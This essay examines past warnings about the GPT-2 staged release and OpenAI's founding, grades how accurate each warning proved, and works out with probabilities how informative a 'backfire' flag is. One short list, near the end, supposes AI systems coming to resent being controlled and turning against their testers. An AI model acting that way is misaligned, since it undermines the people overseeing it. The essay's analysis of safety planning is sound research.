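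The warnings about OpenAI's founding or about RLHF look impressive only if harmless actions attracted fewer warnings or less well-argued ones. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, so we can compare its fears with what happened. If the release had done harm, it would have counted as a backfire too, because OpenAI's founders had presented openness as a way to make AI safer.

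*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, describes how the worry grew inside OpenAI. In 2018, people told the staff not to release the model before the American midterm elections. By about January, the model was writing fake news about Brexit well enough to alarm the staff. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that withholding the model was also symbolic. He expected people to laugh at the precaution, but thought researchers had to start changing their publishing habits before the danger became serious.

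OpenAI had named the harm, explained that cheap text would make it easier, and changed its decision, so its warning gets a grade 3.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and let four research institutions study the models. Their results confirmed that misuse was possible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one Cornell test found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each version produced propaganda for the ideology it was trained on.

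Hardly anyone seemed to be trying to misuse GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. OpenAI found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and it had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that media coverage of the GPT-2 announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI had created a small attention hazard by describing the danger. Solaiman and colleagues also knew that several governments had experimented with language models, and that skilled criminals or spies would not discuss their plans on a public forum.

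OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. Similarly, when most safety projects are harmless, even a fairly accurate way of predicting backfires can produce mostly false alarms.

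In November OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers had given its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. Other groups had published similar models by then.

### Right about the uses, wrong about the date

Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, revisited the predictions after five years. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) concluded that every malicious use on the list had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. The use he considered most disruptive so far, mass-producing low-grade text for money, was not on the list.

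The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it described fairly well what people would do with its successors. The delay in releasing the full model probably doesn't explain why GPT-2 did so little harm, because the feared wave of misuse still did not follow after November, when anyone could download it. At most, the extra months gave people time to become more sceptical of what they read.

Clark blames part of the error on asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few groups had OpenAI's skill and money, and misuse became common only when ordinary people had simple tools such as ChatGPT. A pre-mortem could easily go wrong in the same way, because people explaining a failure tend to imagine someone like themselves causing it. The leader could ask participants who would do the harm, what skills that person would need, and when that person would have them.

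### The opposite warnings

Many researchers thought OpenAI was doing harm by withholding the model. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, called this counterproductive. She expected it to hurt students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, thought withholding it achieved nothing because dozens of laboratories could have produced similar work within a month or two.

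Copying GPT-2 took longer than that. Shevlane estimates that without the staged release, a malicious person could have downloaded a comparable model four to seven months earlier. Anandkumar was right that researchers lost access, but they lost it for nine months at most. Some responded by building their own models. A team at the University of Washington found OpenAI's terms too restrictive for its research, so it built Grover, a model designed to write and detect fake news, in about two months. In August two graduate students at Brown University released a copy of the full GPT-2, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues offered in *OpenGPT-2* for others to build on. The students had used $500,000 worth of free computing power from Google, which wanted people to train such models on its chips.

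Clark now suspects that fewer copies of GPT-2 would have been made if OpenAI had just released it, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Bostrom warned in 2011 that clumsy secrecy can draw attention to an idea's value. That warning gets a 2, which is generous because he was thinking of enemies rather than annoyed researchers. Withholding GPT-2 could not have made it available sooner than an immediate release would have, so if withholding it backfired, it did so by teaching more people to build such models.

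Another group of critics worried about harm to open science. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's example, leading to fewer publications and something like an arms race between corporate giants. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, thought that OpenAI might end the open-source culture that had helped AI research grow.

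That culture did not end. Salesforce released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September 2019, and Meta and others later released open models the size of GPT-3. But EFF's description fits the leading companies fairly well. In 2023 OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, hardware and training method secret, citing both competition and safety, according to Vice. The senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that Nvidia had held back a model in 2019 to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. Nvidia's decision supports EFF's claim that OpenAI's example would spread, but companies with valuable products had strong reasons to become secretive without that example.

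EFF also complained that OpenAI had misled the public by giving journalists access before researchers, which led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The early access and the headlines came before EFF wrote, so this complaint was not a prediction.

The most careful critic was Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop the methods behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) expected that releasing the model would bring malicious use sooner, and that withholding it would leave the public with fewer defences and less understanding. He didn't know which was worse. He was right that copying the model would take at least a couple of months. But withholding the model didn't stop work on defences. OpenAI published a large set of GPT-2's outputs in May for people to build detectors with, and the Grover team released its own detectors.

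These objections came after the February announcement, but OpenAI still had eight months of decisions ahead and could act on them. Its staff debated Anandkumar in public. Zhang suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date, which would have answered some of the complaints without giving up much. OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

### The student who changed his mind

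In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes the technical work. He had spent about 200 hours and used roughly $43,000 worth of free computing power from Google. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed.

Clark and two of GPT-2's creators called Leahy and explained how propagandists might use it. Leahy came away more worried but still inclined to release his copy. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, who thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm. But Shlegeris argued that labs would one day build something dangerous, and that researchers needed to get used to letting one another take their time. This persuaded Leahy completely. He had published his plan on 6 June, and on 13 June he announced that he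 would not go ahead.

Most people who had replied to him favoured release, so a majority vote would not have stopped him. The argument about misuse, which he had already considered at length, did not stop him either. He changed his mind because a critic he admired raised a consideration he had missed. Planners therefore have good reason to read objections as well as count them.

Leahy's decision had little practical effect. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) reported that his copy was much worse than the original, with a perplexity of 109 on one standard test, against 8.6 for GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had released in February. Ten weeks later, the Brown students released a much better copy without discussing their plans with OpenAI's policy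 team. Like the Paris physicists who published while Szilárd's colleagues kept quiet, they had not joined others in holding back. VentureBeat reported that Leahy later helped EleutherAI in its attempt to build an open copy of GPT-3.

### False alarms about funding and openness

Hoffman's 2017 essay scored 3 for its warning about a race. It also warned that OpenAI would draw money and attention away from real safety work, which Hoffman thought more likely than a race. But OpenAI's language models became central to research on advanced AI, including safety research, and the safety field grew. It might have grown faster without OpenAI, but the diversion Hoffman described largely did not happen, so judging him only by his warning about a race would overrate his foresight.

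In March 2017, Open Philanthropy discussed the risk that OpenAI, its own grantee, might spread breakthroughs that laboratories needed to keep secure. OpenAI did publish its scaling results in 2020, but it sold access to its most powerful models instead of giving them away, so that risk largely did not materialize. The main complaint against the grant now is that it sped up the AI race, a risk Open Philanthropy did not mention.

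People also worried that talk of extinction would discredit AI research and frighten away its funders. DeepMind evidently feared for its reputation, since one commenter remembers it coaching its researchers to dismiss such talk as science fiction. Funding continued, however. Clark's 2024 newsletter reports that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had just raised $7.5 billion in debt, and by 2025 AI investment was driving much of America's economic growth. This worry gets no grade because it comes from a memory rather than a dated text.

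| Warning | Predicted harm | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 2017 | OpenAI diverts money and attention from real safety work | Largely did not happen | 3 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | OpenAI spreads breakthroughs that should stay secure | Largely did not happen | 2 |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | Did not happen with GPT-2 | 3 |
| Anandkumar, February 2019 | Withholding hurts researchers with few resources | Happened for up to nine months | 3 |
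| Howard, February 2019 | Withholding leaves fewer defences | Largely did not happen | 2 |
| EFF, February 2019 | Withholding spreads and research becomes a corporate arms race | Partly happened | 3, or 1 if companies closed up for other reasons |
| Zhang, 2019 | Withholding ends AI's open-source culture | Did not happen | 3 |

Four of the seven warnings, plus Zhang's, described a mechanism but largely failed to come true. Three of these five scored 3. A high grade therefore shows that someone thought a danger through and took it seriously, but it is weak evidence that the danger was real.

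### Warnings that nobody can score

People may have prevented some of the predicted harms by listening to the warnings. Alexander feared in 2015 that OpenAI would publish the design of a superhuman AI before anyone had made it safe. Nobody has published such a design, and OpenAI became much less open. His essay may have contributed to that change, since the founders discussed its argument. But Altman was already planning to keep some work private, so OpenAI might have become just as secretive without the essay.

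Other warnings have no deadline. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could make conflict more likely, and a conflict could still happen. The verdict on such a warning can depend on when it is checked. In November 2019, a reviewer would have found no strong evidence of any of the malicious uses OpenAI had listed for GPT-2. In 2024, Clark found that all of them had occurred, mostly with other models. If OpenAI had limited its warning to GPT-2 and to one year, both reviewers would have reached the same verdict.

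A third difficulty is that critics may not say what they fear. In his email to Musk, Hassabis mentioned further considerations but did not name them, so we cannot tell what, if anything, he foresaw.

Leaving out unresolved warnings can make a critic's record look better or worse than it is. Suppose a critic made ten predictions, of which four came true, three failed and three remain unresolved. The success rate is 57% if we ignore the unresolved ones, but it could end up anywhere from 40% to 70%, so a reviewer should give the whole range.

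### How much a flag tells a planner

It is easy to find a way in which a safety plan might do harm. One recent list has eight entries, and its compiler made no attempt to be complete:

- bad regulation, or conflict between great powers
- activism that turns people against the cause
- a takeover by people that proves worse than one by AI
- AI systems that come to resent being controlled
- harm to AI systems that may have interests of their own
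- false reassurance
- a loss of integrity as the field grows
- faster progress in AI

A government institute that tests new AI models might be an excellent idea, even though half the warnings on the list apply to it. Officials might misread its results and write bad rules, and a passed test might reassure people too much. Companies might use the tests to improve their products, and hostile testing might turn AI systems against their testers.

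Suppose that each entry looks like a serious danger for 25% of the plans that will backfire and 14% of the sound ones, independently of the others. The chance that at least one entry does so is

1 − 0.75⁸ = 90% for a plan that will backfire, and

1 − 0.86⁸ = 70% for a sound plan.

If one plan in five backfires, the chance that a flagged plan will backfire is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.74 = 24%.

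A flag raises the planner's estimate of the chance of a backfire by only four percentage points. An unflagged plan has an 8% chance of backfiring, so the planner learns more from the absence of a flag than from its presence, but only about a quarter of plans have no flag.

The result depends on how common backfires are. Karnofsky has said he thinks the odds of his AI safety work doing good are worse than 51 to 49. If half of all plans backfire, a flag still raises the chance of a backfire only slightly, from 50% to 56%.

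More critics would help if they judged independently. If one plan in five backfires, and each critic objects to 90% of the plans that backfire and 70% of the sound ones, six independent critics would all have to object before a backfire became more likely than not. Objections from six critics working from the same list would be much weaker evidence.

A planner can also require several serious dangers before counting a plan as flagged.

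| Serious dangers required | Backfires flagged | Sound plans flagged | Chance that a flagged plan backfires | Chance that an unflagged plan backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 90% | 70% | 24% | 8% |
| At least two | 63% | 31% | 34% | 12% |
| At least three | 32% | 9% | 47% | 16% |

The strictest rule makes a flag far more informative but misses two-thirds of the backfires. It would also miss a single overwhelming danger, so a planner can't rely on the count alone. The right threshold depends on what the planner will do about a flag. One danger may justify a staged release like GPT-2's, which delayed researchers by some months and which OpenAI could end at any time. Abandoning a good project is a much greater loss, and a 24% chance of a backfire would rarely justify it unless the possible harm was far greater than the likely benefit.
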